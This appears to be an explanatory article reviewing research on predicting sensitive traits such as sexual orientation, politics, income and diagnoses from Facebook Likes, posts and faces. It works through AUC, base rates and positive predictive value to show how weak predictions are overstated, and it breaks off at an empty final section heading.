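# Inferring health conditions and other sensitive traits from social media data: how accurate it is, why results fail, and how weak predictions are sold

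## What is inferred from social media and how accuracy is measured

Researchers and companies use what people post, like and share on social networks to estimate facts that those people have not disclosed. Some, such as age, are fairly harmless, but others are sensitive traits, such as an illness, a religion or a sexual orientation, which somebody could use against a person or which the person may wish to keep private. In a well-known early study, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used American volunteers' Facebook Likes, the clicks that show they enjoy a band, brand or television series, to estimate, among other things, which men were gay. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay in the study had any link to an openly gay page. The predictions relied mostly on popular Likes such as "Britney Spears"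 and "Desperate Housewives", each of which is only a moderate hint. According to the abstract, the combined Likes distinguished gay from heterosexual men "in 88% of cases", which is easily misread as the share of men classified correctly.

Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, found 327 studies, published up to October 2018, that predicted personal attributes automatically from online traces. Most predicted gender (241 studies) or age (157). Only nine covered health, eight religion and seven sexual orientation. Those interested in such predictions include marketers who want to target advertisements, governments, and forensic investigators who need to know whether someone online is who they claim to be. Cambridge Analytica, a data analytics company, used data from about 87 million Facebook accounts without their owners' explicit consent,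 supposedly to target political advertising. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, name salary negotiations as another possible use, one that people might object to. Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, hope to screen consenting patients for depression, which doctors often miss.

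### From posts to a prediction

Researchers use much the same method for every trait. They collect traces of people's behaviour, turn them into numbers, label each person, train a model on the numbers and labels, and test it on people whose data was not used in training.

Likes are the easiest social media data to turn into numbers. Kosinski and colleagues made a table with a row for each of 58,466 volunteers and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, entering a 1 if the user had liked the item and a 0 if not. The average user had 170 Likes, so the table was almost entirely zeros, and a model with a separate weight for every column would have fit many coincidences. They therefore compressed the table with singular value decomposition, which combines Likes that tend to occur together into a small number of columns called components. They kept 100 components per user, but only 30 for sexual orientation,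 where fewer users had labels.

Text takes more work. One method counts words from lists that psychologists drew up beforehand, such as a list of sad words or a list containing "I", "me" and "my". Another, latent Dirichlet allocation, leaves the making of the lists to an algorithm, which groups words that often occur in the same company. The groups, called topics, can include slang and misspellings that no psychologist would have thought of. Merchant, Asch and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, formed 200 topics and scored each of 999 patients on each topic:

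score of a person on a topic = sum over all words of p(topic | word) × p(word | person)

The last term is the word's share of all the words the person wrote, and the term before it measures how strongly the word belongs to the topic. If "pain" makes up 2% of someone's words and has a weight of 0.5 in a topic, and "hospital" makes up 1% and has a weight of 0.8, the two words add 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.018 to the score. Merchant and colleagues also used 500 single words and word pairs, so they described each patient with 700 numbers.

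In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, Kosinski (2021) took profile pictures of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and a dating site, cropped them to the face, and ran them through an open-source face-recognition program. The program turns each face into 2,048 numbers, which are normally used to check whether two pictures show the same person. Kosinski used them to predict whether each person was liberal or conservative.

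Data about a person's friends can also reveal traits that the person doesn't disclose, because friends tend to resemble each other in age, interests and place of residence. Hinds and Joinson point out that this complicates consent, since information one user shares can expose something another user has kept private.

To train and test a prediction model, researchers need a label for each person that records whether they have the trait. Kosinski and colleagues took sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field of the Facebook profile and labelled 4.3% of the men homosexual. For personality they used a 20-item questionnaire. Eichstaedt and colleagues looked for diagnosis codes in hospital records. Other researchers use proxy labels taken from online behaviour, such as a tweet containing "I have depression", which have their own problems. Results show only how well a model predicts the label,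 which may differ from the trait itself. A gay man who declared an interest in women counts as heterosexual in the Likes data, so the 88% measures how well Likes predict what men declared on their profiles.

Training then means choosing weights. For a yes-or-no trait the usual tool is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + βₖCₖ

Here the Cs are the person's numbers, p is the estimated probability of the trait, and the computer picks the α and βs that bring p closest to the labels. For a quantity such as age, the quantity itself replaces the left-hand side.

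With 700 numbers for each of 999 patients, a model will fit some weights to chance patterns. Merchant and colleagues guarded against this with cross-validation. They split their patients into ten equal parts, trained the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test once. They also chose the 500 words again each time, using only the nine training parts. Choosing them from all the patients would have let information about the test patients reach the model, which is called data leakage.

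Many studies skip these precautions. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist for scientific work that uses machine learning, cites a review of 100 neuropsychiatry studies that claimed to predict patient outcomes. Of these, 45 reported only how well the model fitted the data it was built on. Cross-validation avoids this problem by testing the model on people held back from training, but those people come from the same dataset, so it cannot show whether the model works in another country or on another platform.

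### Scores for traits that a person has or lacks

A trained model gives every person a score, and someone has to choose a cut-off above which to flag people. Four quantities describe what happens next. Sensitivity is the share of people with the trait whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the model leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of the population that has the trait. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have it, and it follows from the other three:

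positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The top line counts the correct flags, and the bottom line counts all flags.

Most studies report a fifth number, the area under the curve (AUC), because it does not depend on any particular cut-off. The curve, called the receiver operating characteristic curve, plots the share of people with the trait whom the model flags against the share of people without it whom the model flags by mistake, at each cut-off from the strictest to the laxest. The AUC is the chance that a random person with the trait gets a higher score than a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

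The 88% figure in Kosinski and colleagues' abstract comes from their AUC of 0.88 for men. A "case" in the abstract is a pair of men, one labelled gay and one labelled heterosexual, and the gay man has the higher score in 88% of such pairs. Outside a study, the task is to classify one man at a time, without knowing that exactly one of two men is gay. In a population where 4.3% of men are labelled gay, a rule that calls every man heterosexual is right 95.7% of the time without using any Likes.

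To get from an AUC to numbers of people takes one assumption: that the scores of people with and without the trait form two bell curves of equal width. Call the distance between their centres d′, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. Pick one person at random from each group and subtract one score from the other. The difference follows a bell curve centred on d′ with a standard deviation of √2, and the AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero. That chance is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Turning the formula round gives

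d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Kosinski made the same conversion in the study of faces, where an AUC of 72% became a distance of 0.83. (The formula gives 0.82 if one starts from the rounded 0.72.)

Merchant and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.74 for diabetes, which corresponds to a distance d′ of 1.414 × 0.643, or 0.91. Suppose a model with this AUC is used to predict a condition that 5% of people have. Among 10,000 people, 500 have the condition and 9,500 do not. If the cut-off is set so that the model wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, the cut-off lies 1.28 standard deviations above the healthy average and 1.28 − 0.91 = 0.37 standard deviations above the average of those with the condition. About 36% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the sensitivity is about 36%. The model flags about 180 of the 500 people with the condition, misses the other 320, and flags 950 healthy people. About 16%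 of the 1,130 people it flags have the condition.

The same model classifies about 87% of the 10,000 people correctly, but flagging nobody would be correct for 95% of them. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues warn against using plain accuracy whenever one group is much larger than the other.

Both the base rate and the cut-off move the answer a great deal. The table keeps the AUC at 0.74 throughout.

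| Healthy people wrongly flagged | Sensitivity | Flagged people who have the condition, base rate 1% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 7% | 29% | 66% |
| 10% | 36% | 3% | 16% | 47% |
| 30% | 65% | 2% | 10% | 35% |

A strict cut-off makes each flag more trustworthy but misses nearly everyone who has the condition. A lax one finds two thirds of them and buries them among healthy people. No setting gets round this, and only a higher AUC or a higher base rate would. (Real scores do not form perfect bell curves, so two models with an AUC of 0.74 can differ somewhat at any given cut-off. The general picture survives that.)

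The Likes model does better, though by less than one might expect from the 88% figure. If it also wrongly flagged 10% of heterosexual men, its d′ of 1.66 means it would find 65% of the men labelled gay. About 23% of the men it flagged would have that label. Even in an artificial population with equal numbers of gay and heterosexual men, the best cut-off would classify about 80% correctly.

The base rate also affects how often a questionnaire's positive results are correct. In *Development and validation of the SuPr-10 questionnaire for suicidality assessment*, one cut-off had a sensitivity of 39% and a specificity of 90%, almost the same as in the diabetes example. Yet half of the people above it had attempted suicide, because all 511 participants had depressive symptoms and 21.5% of them had made an attempt. In a population with a base rate of 5%, about 16% of the people above the cut-off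 would have attempted suicide. Goldberg (2014) concluded in *The value of screening in patient populations with high prevalence* that screening for depression may be worthwhile for people with chronic physical illness even where it is not worthwhile for everyone who visits a doctor.

An AUC does not reflect how common a trait is, because it compares one person who has the trait with one who doesn't. Eichstaedt and colleagues matched each depressed patient with five other people, to imitate the frequency of depression in the population, and got an AUC of 0.69. With equal numbers in the two groups, they got 0.68. Under the bell-curve assumption, a model with an AUC of 0.69 that wrongly flagged 10% of people without depression would be right about 36% of the time when it flagged someone in the first sample, and about 74% of the time in an evenly split one. A study that recruits as many ill people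 as healthy ones can therefore report a much higher share of correct flags than the model would achieve in use.

Verbal grades for AUCs don't help much either, because papers define them differently. Eichstaedt and colleagues treat 0.70 as the customary threshold for "good" discrimination, while *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* uses the same value as the threshold for "sufficient". Merchant and colleagues count anything from 0.65 as strong, based on a comparison with body-mass index (weight relative to height), which predicted diabetes among their own patients with an AUC of 0.64.

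### Scores for traits that come in degrees

Personality, income and the severity of depression are matters of more or less, and for these researchers report the correlation r between predicted and true values. To compute it, express each person's two values as distances from the average in standard deviations, multiply the two, and take the mean of the products over everybody. The result is 0 when the two values have nothing to do with each other in this sense and 1 when they move together perfectly. A companion figure is the variance explained:

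R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

When researchers score an ordinary linear regression on the same data they fitted it to, R² equals r squared. On new people, R² can be lower than r squared.

An r of 0.4 is about as good as personality prediction usually gets. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found pooled correlations between digital traces and the five main personality traits ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, which psychologists use, a correlation of 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large.

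What does 0.4 mean for a person? Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, translate it into a probability. If both values follow bell curves, the share of people who are above average on both is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), which for r = 0.4 is 31.55%. Half of all people have an above-average prediction, so among those the share who truly are above average is twice as large:

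chance of being above average, given an above-average prediction = 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π

When r = 0.4, a person with an above-average prediction has a 63% chance of having an above-average true value, compared with 50% by chance. Liu and colleagues use height as an example. In Karl Pearson's data from the 1890s, fathers' and sons' heights correlated at 0.40, and a father of above-average height had a 63% chance of having a son of above-average height. The 63% can also be interpreted much like an AUC. In 63% of randomly chosen pairs of people, the person with the higher prediction also has the higher true value.

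An r of 0.4 corresponds to an R² of 0.16, which leaves 84% of the variance unexplained. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, someone who guessed the average for everybody would typically be off by 10 points, while someone using the predictions would typically be off by √0.84 × 10, or about 9.2.

*What Correlations Mean for Individual People* (Mõttus, 2022) divides people into thirds, which is less crude than splitting them at the average. At a correlation of 0.25, roughly the correlation between conscientiousness and job performance, 43.6% of people in the top third on one measure are also in the top third on the other, compared with 33.3% by chance. At 0.50, the share rises to 54.9%, while 14% are in the bottom third on the other measure. Prediction is hardest for people in the middle third. At 0.25, 34.3% of them are also in the middle third on the other measure, barely better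 than chance. Most correlations in psychology are below 0.30, and Mõttus concludes that sentences like "someone high in x is likely to be high in y" are usually wrong.

### Ranking a large group and judging one person

Weak predictions can still be useful, as the diabetes example shows. If a health service could afford to write to only 1,130 of the 10,000 people, letters sent at random would reach about 56 people with the condition. Letters sent to the 1,130 with the highest scores would reach about 180, three times as many for the same postage, and the 950 healthy recipients would lose a minute each. Weak predictions can help advertisers in the same way, because showing an advertisement to the wrong person costs little. Kosinski argues that modestly accurate predictions from faces can also matter a great deal across a large population, for example in an election.

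Each of the 1,130 people flagged still has only a 16% chance of having the condition. An employer or insurer who treated the flag as a fact would be wrong about five people in six, and the mistake could harm those people far more than a minute lost over a letter. Kosinski and colleagues wrote in 2013 that a prediction could threaten a person's well-being, freedom or even life "even if incorrect". For example, a man wrongly marked as gay in a country that punishes homosexuality could be punished however high the model's AUC is.

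Hiring falls between the two. Mõttus gives the example of an employer who keeps only applicants in the top third for conscientiousness, assuming the correlation of 0.25 given above. High performers make up 43.6% of the applicants kept, compared with 33.3% of all applicants, so most of those kept are still not high performers. The filter also rejects 56.4% of the applicants who would have been high performers. Whether it is worth using depends on how many applicants there are and how much it matters to lose a good one. Either way, it is a poor basis for judging the individual applicants it rejects.

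Whether a given score is good enough depends on how much harm a false flag does, and to whom. One way to benefit from the ranking without judging anyone by it is to use the score only to choose who gets a second, more careful assessment. Eichstaedt and colleagues propose this for depression, with a questionnaire or a clinician providing the second assessment. They suggest a lax cut-off for the first step, so that it misses few people who are depressed.

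### What age and sex already tell

A model that predicts diabetes or income from a person's posts may be doing little more than estimating their age. People of different ages write differently, and diabetes is more common among older people. A buyer who already knows a customer's date of birth would then be paying mostly for information they already have. A fair test measures the posts' incremental value, which is how much they improve a prediction made from age, sex and other known facts. Kapoor and colleagues likewise ask researchers to compare a model with a proper baseline.

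In *Head versus heart*, a study of loneliness and depression among Facebook users, for example, age and gender alone predicted depression scores with a correlation of 0.25. The best model of the users' posts reached 0.31, and combining posts with age and gender reached 0.32. By the formula above, adding the posts to age and gender raises the chance of putting a person on the right side of the average from 58% to 60%. The 0.31 on its own therefore overstates how much the posts add to what age and gender already predict.

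The gain over demographics is sometimes larger. Matz and colleagues found that Likes and status updates together predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43 in a sample of 2,623 Americans, and explained 6% to 16% of the variance beyond a range of socio-demographic facts. For depression, Eichstaedt and colleagues got an AUC of 0.57 from demographics and 0.69 from language, and adding demographics to the language did not improve the prediction.

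Kosinski reran the face comparison using only pairs of people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, because these traits are visible in a photograph and, in the United States, white people, older people and men are more often conservative. Among American dating-site users, the AUC fell from 72% to 68%. Most of the signal therefore came from something other than these traits, though the study could not establish what. Head position and facial expression explained a little of it.

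## Predictions checked against people's own answers

Volunteers can give researchers access to their social media accounts and fill in a survey, so that the researchers can test how well the account data predict the answers. This method is inexpensive and covers traits that no official record contains, such as openness to new experience or satisfaction with life. Several of the best-known results come from myPersonality, a Facebook application in which people took personality tests and gave access to their profiles between 2007 and 2012. David Stillwell, who owned the application, was one of the researchers.

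### The Facebook Likes study of 2013

Kosinski and colleagues recruited 58,466 American volunteers through myPersonality. Their average age was 25.6, and 62% were women. The researchers tested every model with tenfold cross-validation. Some labels came from Facebook profile fields rather than from survey answers, and the researchers labeled ethnicity by looking at the profile pictures of 7,000 randomly chosen users.

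| What the model had to tell apart | Source of the label | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans and Caucasian Americans | Profile picture | 0.95 |
| Men and women | Profile field | 0.93 |
| Gay and heterosexual men | "Interested in" field | 0.88 |
| Democrats and Republicans | Profile field | 0.85 |
| Christians and Muslims | Profile field | 0.82 |
| Lesbian and heterosexual women | "Interested in" field | 0.75 |
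| Users and non-users of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | Online survey | 0.65 to 0.73 |
| Parents together or separated before the user was 21 | Online survey | 0.60 |

The paper states that these figures are AUCs and defines the term correctly, but a few lines later it says that African Americans and Caucasian Americans "were correctly classified in 95% of cases". The abstract uses similar wording without the definition, so readers easily misunderstand the 88%. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of heterosexual men, only about 23% of the men flagged would have the label, as calculated earlier. For women, the AUC is 0.75 and only 2.4% had the label, so with a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of heterosexual women, about 8% of the women flagged would have it.

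The comparisons are also easier than they look because they leave out everyone who fits neither group. The political comparison covers only the 9,752 people, about a sixth of the volunteers, who had described themselves as liberal or conservative. The religious one covers about a third of the volunteers, all Christian or Muslim. A company that wanted to know its customers' religions would also have to classify Jews, Hindus, atheists and people who have given religion little thought.

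Parental separation is at the bottom of the table, with an AUC of 0.60, but the researchers thought it remarkable that Likes showed any trace of it. People whose parents had separated were more likely to Like statements about relationships, such as a promise to want nobody but one's partner. Under the bell-curve assumption, a model with this AUC would be right for about 59% of people. That is only slightly better than guessing "together" every time, which would be right for 56%, the share of the 766 people in this comparison whose parents had stayed together.

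Age was the easiest numeric trait to predict (r = 0.75). Openness reached 0.43 and extraversion 0.40. Intelligence reached 0.39, based on 1,350 people who had taken Raven's matrices, a reasoning test made of visual patterns. No other personality trait exceeded 0.30, and satisfaction with life was the hardest to predict, at 0.17. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that scores on the life satisfaction questionnaire reflect passing moods, while Likes build up over years.

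Openness, the trait highlighted in the abstract, was predicted almost as accurately as the questionnaire itself measured it. The questionnaire's accuracy was judged by its test–retest correlation, which measures how closely the same people's scores agree when they take the test twice. For openness, this was 0.50. The questionnaire had only 20 questions for five traits, or about four for openness, and a score based on four questions is unreliable. The result is therefore due in large part to the weakness of the test. For the other traits, the predictions reached roughly half the test–retest correlation.

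Most of the Likes that predicted a trait were only indirectly related to it, like "Britney Spears" in the earlier example. "Wicked The Musical" and "Mac Cosmetics" were among the good predictors of male homosexuality, and "Wu-Tang Clan" and "Shaq" of male heterosexuality. "Curly Fries" was associated with high intelligence, for no obvious reason. Personality researchers call such unintended traces behavioural residue, a term that Hinds and Joinson also use for digital traces. These indirect associations make it hard to hide a trait by avoiding obviously related pages. They are also specific to a time and place, so a model built on them would need retraining as tastes changed.

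Accuracy also depended on how many Likes a volunteer had. One Like was enough to predict better than guessing, and further Likes improved accuracy by smaller and smaller amounts. Half of the volunteers had 68 Likes or fewer.

### Are Likes a better judge than friends?

Two years later, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), by part of the same team, drew even more attention. The study used 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from Likes correlated with the volunteers' scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for descriptions that Facebook friends gave on a separate questionnaire. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Facebook's Infection*, reported that the model needed 10 Likes to outperform a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a parent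 or sibling and 300 for a spouse, and that an average user had about 227.

The study measured accuracy by how closely a judgment matched people's own answers about themselves. This favored the model, which had been trained on other people's answers to the same questionnaire and so had learned how people who like Salvador Dalí or meditation tend to describe themselves. A friend has no such training and may see someone differently from how they see themselves. If a man thinks he is easy-going and his colleagues don't, their ratings count as less accurate even if they are right.

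The gap is also small. By the formula used earlier, 69% of people predicted to be above average actually are when the correlation is 0.56, compared with 66% when it is 0.49.

To address the objection about self-description, Youyou and colleagues checked both kinds of judgement against other facts, including substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's judgements predicted these better than the friends' did, and for some of them better than the volunteers' own scores. This is good evidence that the predictions contain information beyond the questionnaire answers. It is weaker evidence that they measure personality better, because Likes carry political information directly (the AUC for party was 0.85 in 2013) and a personality score made from Likes may include some of that information.

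Meta-analyses have found weaker correlations than 0.56. The one by Azucar and colleagues, as summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found 0.39 for openness, 0.35 for conscientiousness and 0.33 for neuroticism, all between the 0.29 for agreeableness and the 0.40 for extraversion given earlier. A 2020 meta-analysis by Marengo and Montag found an average of about 0.3. Adding demographic information improved the predictions in both, in the first mainly for agreeableness and neuroticism. At a correlation of 0.29, 59% of people predicted to be above average actually are.

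Newer studies point in the same direction. In *How social media expression can reveal personality*, which had 3,411 participants, cross-validated correlations for openness and conscientiousness were between 0.39 and 0.48. *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits* (Marengo and Settanni, 2024) compared 601 adults' scores on a personality questionnaire with their Likes from up to ten years before. Conscientious people had consistently Liked fewer leisure and entertainment pages. The sample was small and mostly young, and nearly three quarters were women, but a link that holds over a decade of Likes is unlikely to come from people's mood when they filled in the questionnaire.

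A test from November 2026 had weaker results. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, researchers at the University of Pisa gave large language models a social media user's posts and asked them to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as that user would. They compared the answers with those the models gave without any posts and with general population values. The posts did not consistently help, and more text did not steadily reduce the error. When the researchers gave the models the five trait scores directly, GPT-4 could produce answers that fit them, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism, so the harder step seems to be inferring the scores from the posts.

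The result may conflict less with the meta-analyses than it appears to. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the typical error by only about 5% compared with guessing the average for everyone, and such a small gain is easily lost. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and a newer model might do better.

### Income, loneliness and depression

Of these studies, the income study is the most careful about measuring added predictive value. Matz and colleagues recruited Americans through a paid survey panel in 2015, asked for their total 2014 income, and collected their Likes and status updates. Predictions from Likes alone had a correlation of 0.27 with reported income, compared with 0.41 for status updates and 0.43 for the two together.

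They then asked what a business could have predicted without Facebook:

| Known about the person | Without Facebook data | With Likes and status updates |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender and ethnicity | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Average income in the zip code | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Industry | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Education | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| All of these | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| All of these and personality | 0.43 | 0.49 |

So a Facebook profile was about as predictive as a completed form with a person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, industry and zip code. The profile is useful to someone without the form, but it adds much less for a firm that already has one. It raises the variance explained from 18% to 24%, and the share of above-average predictions that are right from about 64% to 66%. Nearly all of that gain comes from what people write. Adding Likes alone to all the socio-demographic facts left the correlation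 at 0.42.

People with higher incomes wrote more about flights, beaches and Las Vegas, while people with lower incomes used more swear words, emoticons and phrases like "I need". Matz and colleagues judge the predictions good enough for targeted advertising but too crude for salary negotiations, because the model can separate a very low income from a very high one but cannot tell $70,000 from $75,000. They add that employers can simply ask candidates what salary they expect.

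Mood is harder to predict. In *Head versus heart*, the correlation for loneliness was about 0.2, lower than the 0.31 for depression given earlier. At a correlation of 0.2, 56% of people predicted to score above average actually do. These are questionnaire scores, and a high score is a reason to talk to a doctor, not a diagnosis.

### Faces and sexual orientation

Researchers disagree about which features of a photograph make these predictions possible. The fiercest argument followed a 2018 paper by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans*, on predicting sexual orientation from faces. They took 35,326 pictures from an American dating website, about half of them from people looking for a same-sex partner, and turned the faces into numbers with a face-recognition program, a method Kosinski later used to predict political views. Given one picture each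 of a gay and a heterosexual person, the model identified the gay person in 81% of pairs of men and 71% of pairs of women. With five pictures per person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%. Human judges did little better than chance.

The 91% is again an AUC. In *Author Note*, a periodically updated reply to their critics, Kosinski and Wang apply it to a group of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay, as are 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top 10. These figures assume five pictures of each man. With one picture, and the bell-curve assumption, the top 100 would contain about 30 gay men.

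In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) do a similar calculation. They assume that 4% of people are gay and that a detector correctly classifies about 90% of gay people and 90% of everyone else. Only 27% of the people it flags would be gay. They conclude that neither Wang and Kosinski's results nor those of an earlier experiment with student judges suggest that most people flagged in the general population would be gay. Kosinski and Wang's figures suggest that most men flagged at a very strict cut-off would be gay, but that cut-off misses 47 of the 70 gay men.

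Wang and Kosinski pointed to face shape as the cause. In their composite pictures, gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than heterosexual men, and lesbians had wider jaws, shorter noses and smaller foreheads than heterosexual women. The researchers linked this to the theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation.

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offered a more ordinary explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits. Lesbians wore much less eyeshadow than heterosexual women. Gay people wore glasses more often and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them. Heterosexual men under 31 were 75% more likely than their same-sex attracted peers to have a beard, goatee or moustache. Heterosexual men were also 29%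 more likely to work outdoors, which could explain their darker average skin tone, a difference Wang and Kosinski had connected with testosterone.

The differences in face shape could come from the camera angle. A picture taken slightly from below enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead, and the critics think heterosexual men tend to photograph themselves that way. The program is supposed to ignore differences in angle and expression, but it doesn't entirely. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, used the same program's output to tell smiling from neutral faces with 92% accuracy, and to identify faces turned to the right with no mistakes in 576 pictures.

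Agüera y Arcas and colleagues built a rival model that used no photographs. Given pairs of women, one of them lesbian, a rule based on eyeshadow alone picked out the lesbian woman 63% of the time. Seven questions about make-up, hair length, glasses and outdoor work raised this to 70%, against 71% for the face model. The result is strong, but it shows only that grooming and lifestyle could account for the face model's accuracy, not that the model relied on them. The essay gives no matching figure for men, for whom the face model had reached 81%.

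Kosinski and Wang reply that they also tested the model on Facebook pictures, with comparable accuracy, and that the outline of the face alone gave over 70% for men and over 60% for women. Neither result settles the matter, because people choose their Facebook pictures as carefully as their dating pictures, and the outline of a face in a flat image changes with the camera angle. A test on photographs taken at a fixed angle and in the same light, with make-up and glasses removed, would separate the two explanations. The critics cite studies of this kind with human judges, who guessed no better than chance.

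The evidence that the model works on self-chosen pictures is stronger than the evidence for the explanation of why it works. Critics quoted in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* object that the researchers removed some users at random to balance the groups by age, which left room for choices that could affect the result. But Kosinski and Wang list two other teams that repeated the finding with their own data. The title of one of those papers, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), attributes the signal to how people present themselves in photos, as the critics do.

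Kosinski and Wang also argue that the cause matters little for privacy, since people make many choices about their appearance without thinking and would have to change their lives to hide them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that the privacy concern remains. But the cause does affect which pictures are dangerous. If the signal comes from how people present themselves, a passport photograph or a still from a street camera should reveal much less than a dating profile photo.

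### How far the results carry

There is little doubt that the signals exist. Models detect them in people whose data they were not trained on, and sometimes in people from another website or country. Kosinski trained a model on American dating-site users to predict political orientation from facial photographs. Its AUC was 71% on Facebook users, 68% on dating-site users in Canada and 67% on those in the United Kingdom. A model trained on the Facebook users predicted their orientation from one photograph with an AUC of 73%, compared with 66% for a 100-item personality questionnaire, and it did not need them to say anything about politics. Head position, facial expression, glasses and facial hair together reached only 59%, so the model used something beyond these.

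The people in these studies are unusual, though. Those who installed myPersonality wanted to know their personality scores. In the study of 3,411 users, every participant with a recorded post count had written more than 500 posts, and half had written more than about 2,600. Matz and colleagues had 4,203 people left after removing those who failed an attention check or whose account appeared more than once. They then dropped 1,580 of these, more than a third, because they had fewer than 10 Likes or fewer than 500 words of status updates. A company would have no usable prediction for such people.

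Kosinski's political labels have a similar gap. On the dating website, 27% of users called themselves conservative or very conservative and 23% liberal or very liberal. The other half were centrists, chose another label or didn't know, and he left them out. For his Facebook sample, he also required people to give consistent answers on their profile and on two survey questions. It is easier to tell committed liberals from committed conservatives than to classify the politics of everyone in a town.

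The Facebook evidence is also old. The Likes come mostly from 2007 to 2012, when pages had names like "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" and people Liked them so that others would see. According to Kosinski and Wang, Facebook stopped making Likes publicly visible within weeks of the 2013 paper. Likes are now harder for outsiders to collect, but Facebook can still collect them.

The hardest limit to get around is that these studies cannot show whether their predictions work on men who hide that they are gay, who have the most to lose. Every man labelled gay had said so somewhere, on a Facebook profile or a dating site. For their test on Facebook pictures, Wang and Kosinski chose men who were looking for a male partner and had Liked at least two pages such as "I love being gay". Gelman and colleagues point out that such men want others to know, and that much of what people call gaydar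 is a way for gay people to signal to one another. A man who keeps his orientation secret may avoid those signals, or he may reveal it through Likes for musicals and cosmetics, as the men in the Likes data did.

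## Predictions checked against medical records

Researchers can check predictions of illness against diagnoses in medical records, rather than against what people say about themselves in questionnaires and profile fields. They need posts and records from the same person, and much of the evidence comes from one project at the University of Pennsylvania. Since March 2014, its researchers have asked patients to log in to Facebook through an app that copies their past status updates, and to give the team access to their medical records. More than 6,000 people have contributed so far, according to the project's web page, *Social Mediome*.

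### Twenty-one groups of diagnoses

Merchant and colleagues ran the broadest test. By October 2015, 1,772 patients had agreed to share their Facebook data, and the researchers kept the 999 who had written at least 500 words, for a total of about 20 million words. They grouped the diagnosis codes in these patients' medical records and kept the 21 groups that each covered at least 30 patients, from pregnancy and skin disorders to alcohol abuse.

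They built three models for each group. The language model used the 700 numbers per patient described earlier and averaged the results of 1,000 decision trees. The demographic model used only age, sex and race. The combined model averaged the probabilities from the other two, giving more weight to whichever had the higher AUC on the training patients.

Language alone predicted all 21 groups better than chance, and predicted ten of them better than demographics did. The combined model beat demographics for 18 groups, so posts added predictive information for those. The table below shows five of the groups where posts improved most on demographics. Its last column uses the bell-curve assumption to estimate the share of people with the condition whom the model would flag if it also flagged 10% of people without it.

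| Diagnosis group | Patients with it | AUC | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (women only) | 323 | 0.79 | 44% |
| Diabetes | 49 | 0.74 | 36% |
| Anxiety | 122 | 0.66 | 24% |
| Depression | 149 | 0.64 | 22% |
| Psychoses | 73 | 0.58 | 16% |

In their abstract, Merchant and colleagues call language "particularly effective" at predicting diabetes, anxiety, depression and psychoses. For psychoses, the phrase fits the gain over demographics, which was large because age, sex and race must have predicted psychoses barely better than guessing. It cannot refer to accuracy, since they count an AUC of 0.6 as moderate and the model would flag 16% of patients with psychoses and 10% of those without.

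The study still has strengths. The researchers guarded against data leakage, corrected for the number of comparisons they made, and compared the posts with a fair baseline. The posts also predicted diabetes better than body-mass index, which doctors use every day and which had an AUC of 0.64.

Body-mass index alone, however, is only a modest predictor of diabetes. None of the three models included it, so it is unclear how much the posts would add for someone who already knew a patient's weight. Age was also a weaker predictor than it would be in the whole population, because 70% of the patients were 30 or younger and so were close in age.

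The diabetes figure is also imprecise because it is based on 49 cases. The usual formula for sampling error gives an AUC range of about 0.66 to 0.82. Even if the AUC is exactly 0.74, only about 16% of the people flagged in the earlier example would have diabetes.

Merchant and colleagues used each patient's whole timeline, including posts written after the diagnosis. A woman who wrote about her newborn son would raise her score for pregnancy, and this would count as a correct prediction. The study shows that posts can reveal conditions doctors have already recorded, which is useful to someone who cannot see the record, but it doesn't show that posts can forecast an illness.

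### Religious words and diabetes

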